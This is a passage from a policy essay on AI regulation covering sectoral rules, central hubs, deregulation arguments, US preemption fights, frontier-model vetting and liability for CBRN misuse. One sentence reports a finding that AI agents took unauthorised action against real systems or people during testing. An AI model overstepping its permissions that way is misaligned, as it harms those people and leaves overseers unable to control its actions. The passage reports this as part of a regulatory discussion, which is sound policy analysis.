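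That leaves the principles easy to ignore and easy to withdraw. The United States has had a similar problem with rules that rest on an agency's reading of older law. The Carnegie Endowment analysis cites the requirements for explaining algorithmic credit decisions, which changed between the Trump and Biden administrations. Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style*, describe the federal approach as piecemeal and voluntary, with much of it in non-binding sectoral guidelines, while the states have been very active in making binding rules.

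### China's rules for each application

China also began with narrow rules, but it divided them by type of algorithm rather than by industry. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, cover systems that select news, set prices or assign jobs to delivery drivers. Providers must avoid price discrimination and overly demanding workloads, and must "vigorously disseminate positive energy". A second set, on synthetic media, requires a person's consent before anyone uses the technology to manipulate their face or voice. Neither the workload limits nor the consent requirement would make sense for the other technology, which is the usual argument for separate rules.

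The two sets of rules share an algorithm registry. Developers must file information such as their training data and security risks, and officials can consult the filings whichever rule required them. Regulators can also use the registry for new rules instead of building a separate reporting system for each one. When China regulated generative AI services in 2023, it required many of them to file with the registry as well.

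Other countries may find the registry easier to copy than the rest of China's approach. Some Chinese requirements are so vague that they mainly shift power from companies to officials, who can demand almost any change. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) describes a system of strong state control in which private firms are effectively subordinate. A regulator with that much discretion can fill gaps in its rules informally, whereas a British or American agency would have to defend its authority in court.

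China may not stay with narrow rules. Its early internet regulations became the basis for a broader Cybersecurity Law, and the Carnegie analysis suggested in 2023 that AI rules could go the same way. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. That could mean a comprehensive statute or just more rules like the current ones.

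### What general-purpose models change

Sector regulation works best when a company builds a product for a stated purpose, so it is harder to apply to general-purpose models. The FDA has authorised AI devices for three decades, but as of September 2026 it had authorised none that uses generative AI, although in March it gave a "breakthrough" designation to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. In August it published a discussion paper asking the public basic questions about how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

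Wang and colleagues explain why the older tools fit general-purpose language models badly. Developers train a task-specific system on examples with known answers, such as past loans and whether borrowers repaid them. A general-purpose language model instead learns by predicting missing words in huge amounts of text, and other people find uses for it afterwards. The paper identifies four resulting differences, only some of which support the case for sector regulators.

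The strongest argument for sectoral regulation is that AI models are general-purpose. One model can screen tenants, draft contracts and write children's stories, which raise concerns about discrimination, confidentiality and suitability for children. These uses share mostly technical features, such as the model's size or training compute, from which a regulator can learn little about any particular harm. Rules for the model as a whole therefore tend to cover many uses but address each only superficially, and Wang and colleagues would rather regulate applications and their effects.

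The same reasoning also partly supports horizontal rules. Task-specific systems for hiring, lending and housing all help someone make decisions about people, so Wang and colleagues think common rules on notice, explanation and discrimination make sense for them. Their point about generality counts against a single rulebook for general-purpose models, but not against a cross-sector law on automated decisions like the one Colorado first enacted.

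The difficulty of testing AI only partly supports the case for sectoral regulators. An evaluator can check a loan model against reserved cases with known outcomes, and others can repeat the test. General-purpose models have no single task to check, so developers use benchmarks, often sets of multiple-choice questions that may resemble real work only slightly. Fine-tuning or a different prompt can then change how the model behaves. Wang and colleagues conclude that tests of the bare model, like those in California's failed SB 1047, may check for harm in the wrong place. This favours a regulator who tests the finished product with its actual users. But the finished product can also be hard to test. Patients may ask a medical chatbot anything, in any words, so no reserved set of cases will cover every question.

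General-purpose models also raise legal issues that task-specific systems rarely did, including defamation, copyright in a model's output, and controls on CBRN weapons. Each area has its own experts and tolerance for risk. Copyright lawyers argue over fair use after the fact, while weapons control officials take precautions under uncertainty. A single AI policy could overlook these differences. This is a good argument for existing law and specialist knowledge, but a weaker one for industry regulators, since none is responsible for defamation, and weapons control belongs largely to security agencies and international regimes.

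The strongest objection to a purely sectoral approach concerns the AI supply chain. If a start-up fine-tunes a general-purpose model to advise patients on medication and the product recommends a dangerous dose, the health regulator can question the start-up. But the start-up may know little about how the original developer trained the model, and the developer can reply that it never foresaw this use. Courts are reluctant to hold the maker of a general tool liable for everything that customers do with it. They would not, for example, blame a telephone company for a robbery that criminals planned by phone.

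Under American product liability law, a component supplier is liable mainly if the component itself was defective or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the final product. To apply this rule, a court must be able to tell the component from the product. Fine-tuning merges the two, and working out who caused the bad advice could make a case long and expensive. Yet the developer is often the only party able to change the underlying model. Wang and colleagues add that such developers are few and have great market power. A hospital or start-up will therefore struggle to obtain by contract the information its regulator wants.

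### Where sectoral rules stop

The mapping by Schwab and colleagues gives some idea of how far sectoral rules extend in practice across 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. By 30 July 2026, these jurisdictions had 101 instruments dealing with general-purpose AI, including drafts and guidance. Of these, 25 were sectoral, and half the jurisdictions had no sectoral instruments. The sectoral instruments contained 97 of the 382 provisions that the researchers coded.

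These figures understate how much existing law applies to AI, because the researchers left out statutes that never mention AI, such as general bans on fraud or discrimination. The mapping measures how often governments have deliberately adapted a sector's rules to general-purpose AI.

Where sectoral regulators have acted, their rules can work quickly. The mapping found five instruments for financial services, none of which creates a statutory duty, yet it classed 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at the next inspection. The supervisor already oversees the bank, so it need not wait for a new law. Similarly, Brazil's judiciary requires courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours, with corrective measures as the sanction. Only two other incident-reporting rules in the mapping, both from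 the EU, set out a reporting schedule and a penalty for missing it.

But a supervisor's authority covers only the firms it supervises. Only 25 of the 97 sectoral provisions apply to providers of AI. Only four, three from Singapore and one from Britain, call for evaluating the general-purpose model itself, and none of those four is enforceable. Every enforceable sectoral provision applies to a system already in use inside a supervised organisation. Schwab and colleagues conclude that sectoral rules gain speed and enforceability but lose reach.

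Existing rules can also fail to cover new kinds of AI accident. A bank must report a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious payment. If its AI model gives thousands of customers bad advice without causing any of these, the old reporting duties may not apply. Regulators can fix this when they anticipate the problem. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, for instance, told firms to file reports when they suspect that someone has used generative AI or deepfakes. Faults spread thinly across sectors are harder to deal with. If one model makes similar mistakes in banks, clinics and schools, each regulator may see only a few minor incidents, and none of the 20 jurisdictions has a body responsible for connecting them.

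Some uses of AI have no specialist regulator. A wellness app may fall outside the FDA's authority, and the mapping found no sectoral instrument for education that met its criteria. Agencies with a general remit can cover some of these uses. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies disclose their use of AI, and an expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed said that chatbots on commercial websites there now identify themselves. Consumer law applies across industries, so the case for existing law is not always a case for sectoral law.

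Expertise is also uneven, and the people best able to test a model mostly work in different bodies from the people who can punish a company. The mapping names 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI. Nearly four in five existed before they took on that role, and many of these can enforce rules but were set up for other work. Of the 31 bodies created specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers, and one of those is still a proposal in a Kenyan bill.

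### A central body for the regulators

The usual reply is a hub-and-spoke design, in which a central hub supports the sector regulators but leaves decisions about particular uses to them. The hub might employ machine-learning specialists that a small agency could not afford, train inspectors, and collect incident reports from every field. The NTIA, which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, has proposed several federal tasks that would suit a hub, including keeping registries of high-risk AI uses, harmful incidents and audits, and helping with evaluation and certification where needed. China's algorithm registry and Britain's AI Security Institute already do some of this work.

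A hub could address much of the expertise problem and deal with faults that appear across industries. It could also assign a use of AI that no regulator covers to the regulator with the closest remit, if the law lets that regulator accept it. It could do all this without setting a single accuracy standard for every sector.

Sector regulators may not welcome a broad AI law. Trein, Lemke and Varone (2026), in *Generalist and specialist roles of policy actors*, surveyed more than 190 organisations and individuals involved in AI policy in France, Germany and Switzerland, across banking, health, social welfare and AI policy. Generalists, who work across several fields and included trade unions and public interest groups, were more inclined to support a broad law. Specialists such as professional associations and public administrations leaned towards sectoral rules. In fields with many specialists,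 such as health, respondents were markedly less likely to support bringing their own field into a broader framework.

Trein and colleagues call their evidence indicative, and it can plausibly be read in two ways. Health officials may resist a common framework because they understand risks that outsiders miss, or because they would lose authority. Either way, a hub that only advises is more likely to win their cooperation than one that can overrule them.

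An advisory hub still leaves no one with authority over the model. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 cases, over ten rounds of testing, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. The institute could publish its findings but had no power to make a developer fix the model. Eleven of the jurisdictions in the mapping have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on the results. It has that power because the AI Act places duties directly on model developers.

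A legislature that gave its hub the same power would in effect be passing a law on general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues would allow rules based on a model's technical properties only as a last resort, partly because companies design around them. When the EU regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. Wang and colleagues therefore set three conditions for such rules: regulating uses and effects must be impractical for the danger; the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits must outweigh its costs.

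A biased hiring tool would probably fail the first condition, since discrimination law can already deal with the employer. Help with a biological weapon is a much stronger candidate because the harm is irreversible. Even there, Wang and colleagues want regulators to look beyond the model to every step from a harmful idea to a released pathogen. This means identifying which obstacles current rules depend on, such as scarce materials or laboratory skill, and which of those AI could weaken. If the remaining obstacle is access to materials, regulating the companies that sell them may do more good than regulating the chatbot.

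## The case for broad deregulation with a few targeted rules

Wang and colleagues would regulate uses of AI first and treat rules on models as a last resort. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, nearly reverses that order. In *Ninety-five Theses on AI* (2024), he recommends "targeted regulation with comprehensive deregulation across most sectors". The targeted rules would apply to the few companies that train the most capable models, while hospitals, banks and airlines would mostly have fewer rules than they do now.

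Most of the theses are only a sentence or two long, so readers have to connect them into an argument. Hammond accepts that frontier laboratories should face mandatory safety tests and disclosures for models that cost $100 million or more to train. He would temporarily use training compute to identify these laboratories, and he considers the expense of the tests and disclosures minor compared with the cost of computing. His case for deregulation in the rest of the economy relies on four claims. A comprehensive statute would fix its categories while the technology is still changing. Old laws obstruct the adoption of AI more than new AI laws do. AI will make enforcement cheap, so old laws will become stricter without any vote to change them. And rules on uses of AI often cover more of the economy than rules on the technology itself.

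Hammond supports deregulation partly because it would lower costs. He also thinks progress in AI is accelerating, and that markets and governments will adapt to it better if they have fewer fixed procedures.

### Writing law while the technology changes

The EU's AI Act gives the first claim some support, since legislators had to add a section on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The International Center for Law & Economics similarly argues that waiting has option value, because a legislature can still regulate later with better information instead of acting early and possibly binding companies to the wrong rule for years.

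ICLE's model is a 2004 law on commercial space flight. Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing safety regulations for it until 2023, unless a serious incident occurred. The agency still licensed launches and investigated accidents. Operators had to inform passengers of the risks in writing and obtain their consent, and they remained liable for damages. ICLE credits this restraint with helping to create a thriving industry.

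But space tourists are a small group who have knowingly accepted the risk, and a rocket crash is obvious. A job applicant rejected by software has usually not agreed to any risk and may never find out what happened. Waiting for a serious incident is also a poor plan for the worst dangers, because the first incident could be an epidemic. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that a government that starts building its capacity only when the risks are unmistakable will probably miss its chance to respond proportionately.

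Hammond's compute threshold is also a fixed category that could go out of date. He concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability but defends it for its simplicity. His first claim is therefore a better argument for temporary rules that legislators can easily amend than for no rules.

### Rules for human operators

ICLE lists federal rules written only with human operators in mind. FAA regulations require a pilot to carry a certificate and pass a medical examination. A federal standard for cars requires a foot-operated brake. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays for remote care mainly when it takes the form of a live conversation, so a hospital has no clear way to charge for software that monitors a patient's heart all day.

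Carmakers can apply for an exemption if their vehicle is at least as safe as the standard requires, but the process is slow. General Motors applied in January 2018 for a self-driving car based on its Chevrolet Bolt. The regulator took 15 months to ask for public comment, and GM withdrew its application in 2020, before the regulator had made a decision.

A regulator can replace a foot-brake requirement with a test of how quickly the car stops without reducing anyone's protection. ICLE mostly asks for changes of this kind, so the usual objection to deregulation, that old rules protect people, doesn't apply to most of its proposals. The objection is stronger for credit. American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse a loan, which is difficult if they use a model they can't interpret. ICLE would accept explanations that meet set standards of documentation and testing, even if the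 model remains partly opaque. That would let lenders use more accurate models, but a rejected borrower might get a vaguer answer and have less to contest.

Someone therefore has to sort the old rules one by one. "Comprehensive deregulation" is a misleading name for that work, because much of what ICLE proposes is new law, including performance standards for autonomous aircraft and a provisional approval route for AI medical devices with required follow-up studies. The FDA's change control plans also came about through new law, an amendment to device law.

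Hammond's institute, the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator starts with a new service and lifts the rules that block it so that companies can try it. The institute thinks amending rules one at a time takes too long. Its 2026 paper *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* cites Utah's approval of an AI service that renews prescriptions. Only patients who use that service lose some protection.

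It's harder to establish that old laws are the main barrier. ICLE gives examples but doesn't compare old laws with other barriers, and it also blames conflicting state AI laws. One of its examples has a different cause. Officials at the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Energy lacked guidance on low-risk tools and banned generative AI software for their staff over security concerns. The claim is still persuasive in aviation, medicine and lending, especially since the heaviest duties in Colorado's original Act never applied and the EU's high-risk duties don't apply yet. Old laws are probably a much smaller barrier in lightly regulated fields such as advertising.

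### When enforcement becomes cheap

Hammond's third and least familiar claim is about enforcement. Legislators often write strict rules expecting officials to catch only some violations. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, gives the example of a Maryland motorway with a limit of 55 miles per hour, where driving that slowly would risk a collision from behind. He calls such arrangements "optimal hypocrisy". If AI can watch every driver and read every company's records, the written rule applies in full. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III*, Hammond makes the broader point that the costs of monitoring and enforcement help shape institutions.

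Suppose a city requires restaurants to record their fridge temperatures every hour and fines them $2,000 for each day of missing records. Inspectors catch one missing day in 50, so the expected penalty for skipping a day is $2,000 × 0.02, or $40. Keeping the records costs $150 a day in staff time, and many restaurants don't bother. The city then buys an AI system that detects 30 missing days in 50. The expected penalty rises to $2,000 × 0.6, or $1,200, which makes the rule 30 times as strict even though its text hasn't changed.

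Whether this is bad depends on how much harm the records prevent. If a missing day causes $20 of illness on average, restaurants now spend $150 to prevent $20 of harm, and the city should drop the rule. If it causes $500 of illness, the city was wrong to enforce the rule so loosely before. TechRadar's *AI and the Future of Law Enforcement* warns against perfect enforcement of imperfect laws but also expects fewer dangerous products and less tax evasion.

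Instead of repealing the rule, the city could set the fine at about $67, which would restore the old expected penalty of $40. Officials can't scale down a penalty as easily when it is a lost licence or a criminal record. Cheap enforcement is a good reason to review old rules and their penalties, but it doesn't show that most of those rules should be repealed.

AI may also make rules cheaper to follow. O'Keefe and Frazier argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI systems can take over many compliance tasks. If a sensor and some software could keep a restaurant's fridge records for $5 a day, strict enforcement would add little burden. But automation helps only where the burden is paperwork, so it would not help a company whose car is illegal because it has no foot brake.

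Cheaper enforcement might not be effective immediately, either. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* presents an economic model in which a company caught by a regulator can modify its violation, and the regulator must then detect the new version. Unless the regulator invests beyond a certain threshold, more monitoring may add to its workload without reducing harm. If that is right, small firms under simple rules will feel cheaper enforcement first, because they have the least room to change their conduct.

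### Uses, models and conduct

Dean Ball, who later wrote the proposal for company-based triggers with Ramakrishnan, replied to the fourth claim within days. In *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, Ball agreed that reporting requirements for frontier models were basically fine and that the spread of AI would require broad deregulation. But he thought Hammond had overlooked that a legislature can regulate conduct as well as models or uses, so that fraud is illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses.

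Ball's example was the AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. At the launch of GPT-4o in 2024, an OpenAI researcher pointed his phone's camera at himself and asked the model to guess his mood. Any teacher or employee could do the same, so Ball asked whether ChatGPT was now unlawful in European schools and workplaces. A person may lawfully read a colleague's face, and Ball saw no obvious reason to forbid software from doing so.

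In a comment under the post, someone who was evidently Hammond agreed that conduct rules are better than use rules, but said they are still broader than a compute threshold for choosing which laboratories to oversee, and largely beside the point. That seems correct, because conduct rules determine which acts are wrong, and a country can have them and still use a compute threshold to decide which companies the government watches.

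But Ball's comparison has a weakness. A manager who reads one face in a meeting is doing something very different from a company whose cameras score every employee's mood all day. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, reports that Ball has since said that legal categories such as "surveillance" increasingly fail to match what AI can do at scale. Hammond's enforcement argument leads to the same conclusion, because if cheap monitoring changes the practical effect of old prohibitions, it changes the effect of old permissions too.

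Recent laws fit the fourth claim only partly. California's SB 53 is triggered by the type of model and reaches few companies, while Colorado's original Act was triggered by how AI is used and would have reached many. But the removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act is also triggered by a use, and it is narrow. A law's breadth depends at least as much on how legislators define the use or model as on which of the two they choose.

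### Why many small rules are a problem

Supporters of deregulation also tend to distrust narrow vertical rules because, although each one leaves most of the economy alone, the rules accumulate. Levine (2025), in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, points to the hundreds of AI proposals that state and local lawmakers made in two years, and asks what companies could otherwise have done with the money and time.

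ICLE describes a firm that sells hiring software in New York City, California and Colorado. New York City requires bias audits. California makes employers keep AI-related employment records for four years and holds them responsible for discrimination even when the tool comes from a vendor. Colorado's original Act, which has since been changed, would have added a duty of care. The firm would have had to work under three definitions of its software and complete three sets of paperwork.

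Such costs are largely fixed, so they favour incumbents. To take invented figures again, ten rules that each cost $50,000 a year in legal review would consume a tenth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion. The larger company might even welcome the rules if they kept the start-up out of the market.

Some state rules also have effects far beyond the state. California requires providers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. Developers can't sensibly train a separate model for each state, so ICLE regards the requirement as a national standard that voters in other states had no say in.

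These costs are real, but they come mostly from duplication. The three laws in ICLE's hiring example don't conflict, and the firm could often satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest. EU officials used nearly the same argument as ICLE to support a single AI law. The accumulation of small rules is a reason to coordinate them. Whether legislators should do that with one general rule or with fewer rules depends on how much good each small rule does.

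### Those who want existing law only

ICLE shares Hammond's view of old regulations but not his support for oversight of frontier laboratories. It recommends "strategic forbearance", in which agencies enforce technology-neutral laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while they gather evidence about AI. The writer Adam Thierer advocates a similar approach called "permissionless innovation". As Winter and Bullock describe it, the government would only enforce existing laws and encourage industry to regulate itself.

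ICLE's best evidence is that agencies already bring cases. The Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its software could do legal work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled with iTutorGroup for $365,000 over recruiting software that allegedly rejected older applicants automatically. Both cases were fairly easy to understand, since DoNotPay had made its claim publicly and iTutorGroup had allegedly programmed an age limit. If the recruiting software had instead learned from past hiring to score older applicants lower, investigators would have found no such instruction.

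The two positions conflict on frontier models. ICLE asserts that safety protocols, disclosures and audits have little correlation with safety. Hammond wants tests and disclosures for these models because he believes they will soon have capabilities that even many advocates of open-source AI would consider too dangerous to release.

Stout, who also works at ICLE, is somewhere between them. He rejects a popular proposal to have licensed private organisations verify AI systems, partly because companies would pay the verifiers who judge them, as they do credit-rating agencies. He also worries that central oversight would slow the spread of defensive AI, which he thinks every firm will eventually need. But he thinks the danger lies in particular capabilities and who can access them. He considers identity checks for the most sensitive access, modelled on banks' checks on new customers, at least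 worth considering, and these would be a new, targeted rule.

### The fight over state laws

Hammond's second claim implies that the federal government should start deregulating with its own old rules. Federal agencies have had orders to look for such rules since January 2025, but the most prominent fight has been over new state AI laws.

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. *Who gets to regulate AI?* (Addicting Info) reports that the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 after members of both parties and Republican governors objected, citing child safety and states' rights. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says the moratorium would have spared generally applicable laws and replaced the rest with "essentially nothing". Republicans tried again in November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement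 of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). President Donald Trump called for a single federal standard the same month.

An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so Trump's order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), put pressure on states instead. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days and to deny those states some federal broadband money. Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws. The order also told the communications regulator to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. It directed White House advisers to draft legislation that would leave in place state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI.

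The advisers' recommendations appeared in March 2026 as the White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026). On regulators, the wording is that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Congress should instead support "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and "industry-led standards". On state law, it should "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". Three kinds of state action would be off limits:

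- States "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", which the White House considers inherently interstate.
- They should not unduly burden the use of AI for "activity that would be lawful if performed without AI".
- They should not "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

States would keep their power to enforce "laws of general applicability", including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They could also still zone AI infrastructure and regulate their own use of AI.

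The second restriction is close to Ball's idea of regulating conduct, but applies it as a limit on the states. The first and third are a problem because they would stop a state from setting rules for how a laboratory develops a model or penalising the laboratory when a customer uses the model to commit a crime, and the White House proposed no federal duty to replace such state rules. Its nearest provision would have Congress ensure that national security agencies have the "technical capacity to understand frontier AI model capabilities" and make plans to deal with any concerns. That understanding would be useful, but the provision wouldn't require a developer to fix a dangerous model.

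The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026) objects to this gap. It notes that five of the framework's seven parts call for new federal action, on subjects such as child safety and fraud. But as under any purely sectoral approach, no regulator would be responsible for general-purpose models, so the risk that they help with bioweapons and autonomous cyberattacks would be left to standards that companies can abandon. The Foundation for American Innovation welcomed the framework overall but similarly criticized the White House for asking for no transparency or safety testing from frontier companies and no protection for whistleblowers. It said the debate over the moratorium had produced a consensus against preemption without a national framework to replace what it removed.

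Defenders of the White House position can reply that national security is a federal responsibility and that states are badly placed to judge frontier models. That is a good reason for Congress to write the rules, but it doesn't justify removing state rules before federal ones exist.

### A supporter of fast deployment accepts vetting

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute found that an attacker with little expertise could carry out extensive attacks using Mythos or a new OpenAI model, and both companies withheld their models from general release. Frazier, who has posts at the Cato and Abundance Institutes, wants AI to spread widely and quickly. But because of these events, he now accepted in *The End of the AI Binary* (2026) that Congress should require vetting before the release of the most capable models,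 a conclusion many supporters of rapid deployment had resisted.

He argues that hospitals and water systems need time to prepare for a model that is very good at breaking into networks, and that the public can wait for it. Private owners hold between 50 and 85 per cent of critical infrastructure, depending on the sector, and many run old software that its makers no longer fix. In 2025 the Defense Department's inspector general found that even the Navy had made minimal progress in dealing with its security weaknesses.

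Frazier sets conditions that distinguish his proposal from a permanent licensing system. Congress must authorise the vetting, because the president has no legal basis for it. Frazier thinks the Defense Production Act, a Korean War emergency law, was not meant for this purpose. In 2024 Hammond defended using the Act, but only to make laboratories disclose information. Frazier also wants more money and staff for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, so that it can clear safe ones quickly. And he wants expiry dates, compulsory reviews and ways to end the vetting if the risks subside.

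Bullock recounts how the White House acted without such a statute. It first arranged voluntary tests of cyber capabilities by executive order. Then, on 12 June, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The government gave Anthropic no due process and relied on powers Congress had designed for other purposes. For a company that values predictable law, this was arguably worse than a licensing statute.

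Also in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required transparency, incident reporting and audits from frontier developers, and in exchange preempted for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. No existing preemption statute contains that phrase, so it was unclear which laws it covered. Bullock considered the federal requirements the best proposal so far and the preemption too broad. He would accept federal rules on catastrophic risk that displace only the equivalent state rules. The sponsors' later FRONTIER Act moves in that direction.

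Other critics object to the trade itself. One campaigner told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Trahan's newer floor preemption idea would answer this objection, but it would give up much of the uniformity that supporters of preemption want. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective", a question Broadband Breakfast raises. For example, a state might require fewer reports than Congress but give whistleblowers stronger protection.

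### Does either half need the other?

Most of the deregulation and most of the targeted rules can be judged separately. The merits of replacing the foot-brake requirement, for example, don't depend on whether anyone tests frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks. They also deal with different harms, so one can't make up for mistakes in the other. A rule against weapons assistance doesn't help a borrower who has lost the right to a clear reason for being refused a loan.

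Stout's argument about defence may partly support deregulation. If hospitals and water companies need AI to protect themselves from attackers who use AI, then old procurement or security rules that delay its adoption make everyone less safe. That is a reason to remove those particular rules, but it has little bearing on rules for credit or aviation.

State laws on frontier development are the main exception, because there the two halves concern the same companies and the same risks. If Congress displaces those laws before passing a federal replacement, it may never pass one. It held dozens of hearings on AI after 2022 without imposing checks on the release of models. The politics are difficult even when both parties want a bill. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, thinks preemption can't pass without a bipartisan bargain, and Ball wrote in *Be It Enacted*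 that his doubts about its prospects had grown since he left government. *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), a commentary in Fortune, called the dispute a looming risk while members were proposing oversight of frontier systems.

In *Failing the Future*, Leicht argues that delay also harms supporters of deregulation. He calls a moratorium without federal rules "empty" preemption. By arguing only about whether to regulate, its supporters give up their influence over how to regulate. After a serious incident, politicians will turn to existing proposals written by other people.

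Some supporters of deregulation fear the opposite, that a few targeted rules will become many. Stout warns that once policymakers treat AI as a single thing, any risk can justify sweeping oversight. Frazier's expiry dates are a sensible precaution, but they work only if Congress can act when the date comes. The Great American AI Act would have had to renew an expiring cybersecurity law from 2015, which suggests that a useful rule can easily lapse along with an obsolete one. Defining narrowly which capabilities and companies a rule covers is probably a better safeguard, since a later legislature would have to vote openly to broaden the rule.

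Old sectoral rules can be repealed whenever a regulator has a better replacement or finds that they no longer protect anyone. But the safest way to displace state rules on frontier development is through the same statute that imposes federal duties in their place.

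## The case for restrictions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse

Even some writers who want government to leave most AI alone make an exception for weapons that could kill on a large scale. Whitaker (2024), in *A Playbook for AI Policy*, calls the American hands-off approach successful for ordinary software such as grammar checkers, and would leave most narrow systems largely unregulated. But he wants the government to oversee the training of the strongest models and examine their weapons applications, because developers don't know exactly what a new model can do until they test it. He also reports wide agreement that a publicly available model should not be able to help someone build a CBRN weapon.

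The exception rests partly on the scale of the harm. A contagious pathogen can spread to other continents, and a court cannot undo that. The person who released it may be dead, unidentified or indifferent to prison, so the threat of punishment deters less than it does for fraud or discrimination. A court could still order the AI developer to pay damages, but that threat is a limited deterrent.

### What a company can't pay

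Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone cause an epidemic that does $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the damage, is $10 billion a year. A safeguard that halves the probability would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year and cost $100 million a year.

A company that could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt has an expected liability of only 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million a year. The safeguard reduces that to $25 million, so the company would spend $100 million to save $25 million, even if a court were certain to hold it responsible for the whole loss.

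In general, if a safeguard costs *c* and lowers the probability of a harm of size *H* by *Δp*, society should want it when *Δp* × *H* > *c*. A company that can pay at most *W* in damages will buy it only when *Δp* × *W* > *c*. If the safeguard costs $100 million a year and lowers the annual probability of harm by 0.05 percentage points, *W* would have to exceed $200 billion. A start-up with $50 million would save only $25,000 a year in expected damages, so liability would barely affect its decision.

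The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) proposes strict liability for the most advanced general-purpose systems, so a developer would pay even if it had been careful. It also proposes joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any responsible company in the supply chain. Both would make payment more likely, and joint liability would let victims draw on more companies' assets, but a court still couldn't collect more than the defendants and their insurers have. Congress dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. In 1957 it capped what the industry would owe after a reactor accident, required operators to carry financial protection, and relied on licences for safety.

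The argument is strongest for small developers, which many proposed AI laws exempt, and weaker for the richest technology companies, a few of which could pay more than $200 billion.

CBRN rules are easier to justify than rules on hiring or credit for two other reasons. Building such a weapon is already a crime, so a ban on helping with one doesn't take a lawful product off the market. And few people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous help, such as detailed assistance in making a pathogen more contagious. Regulators could deny that help to nearly everyone with little harm to legitimate work, and make separate arrangements for the few laboratories that need it. This second reason doesn't apply to biology or chemistry in general, where most knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses.

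### The law on each weapon

Governments already regulate these weapons by type of danger. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies a similar test of purpose to toxic chemicals. It also lists chemicals that countries must declare, and its organisation in The Hague inspects factories. The biological treaty has no inspectors, partly because a laboratory making vaccines and one making weapons can use much the same equipment.

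National laws apply these bans to individuals. In the United States, a person who develops or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. A separate statute makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends it to be used in a violent crime or knows that the student intends to use it that way. An AI developer usually has no such intent and knows nothing about the particular user, so it is much easier to prosecute the attacker than the developer under these laws.

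American rules on pathogens grew out of a case that criminal law did not adequately cover. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist, ordered plague bacteria by post from a supplier of laboratory cultures. Owning the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for how he placed the order. Congress regulated transfers of dangerous pathogens the next year and extended the rules to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001. Laboratories that hold any of roughly 60 "select agents" and toxins must now register with the government, secure their stocks and keep records, and the FBI checks the people with access.

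The select-agent rules control samples and some genetic material, but not the published sequence of a virus, which anyone can download. The government also restricts research through its grants. Under a White House policy of July 2026, some categories of study are too risky to pursue, including dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the director of the National Institutes of Health, who adds that researchers, institutions and funders will all be accountable for reporting high-risk work.

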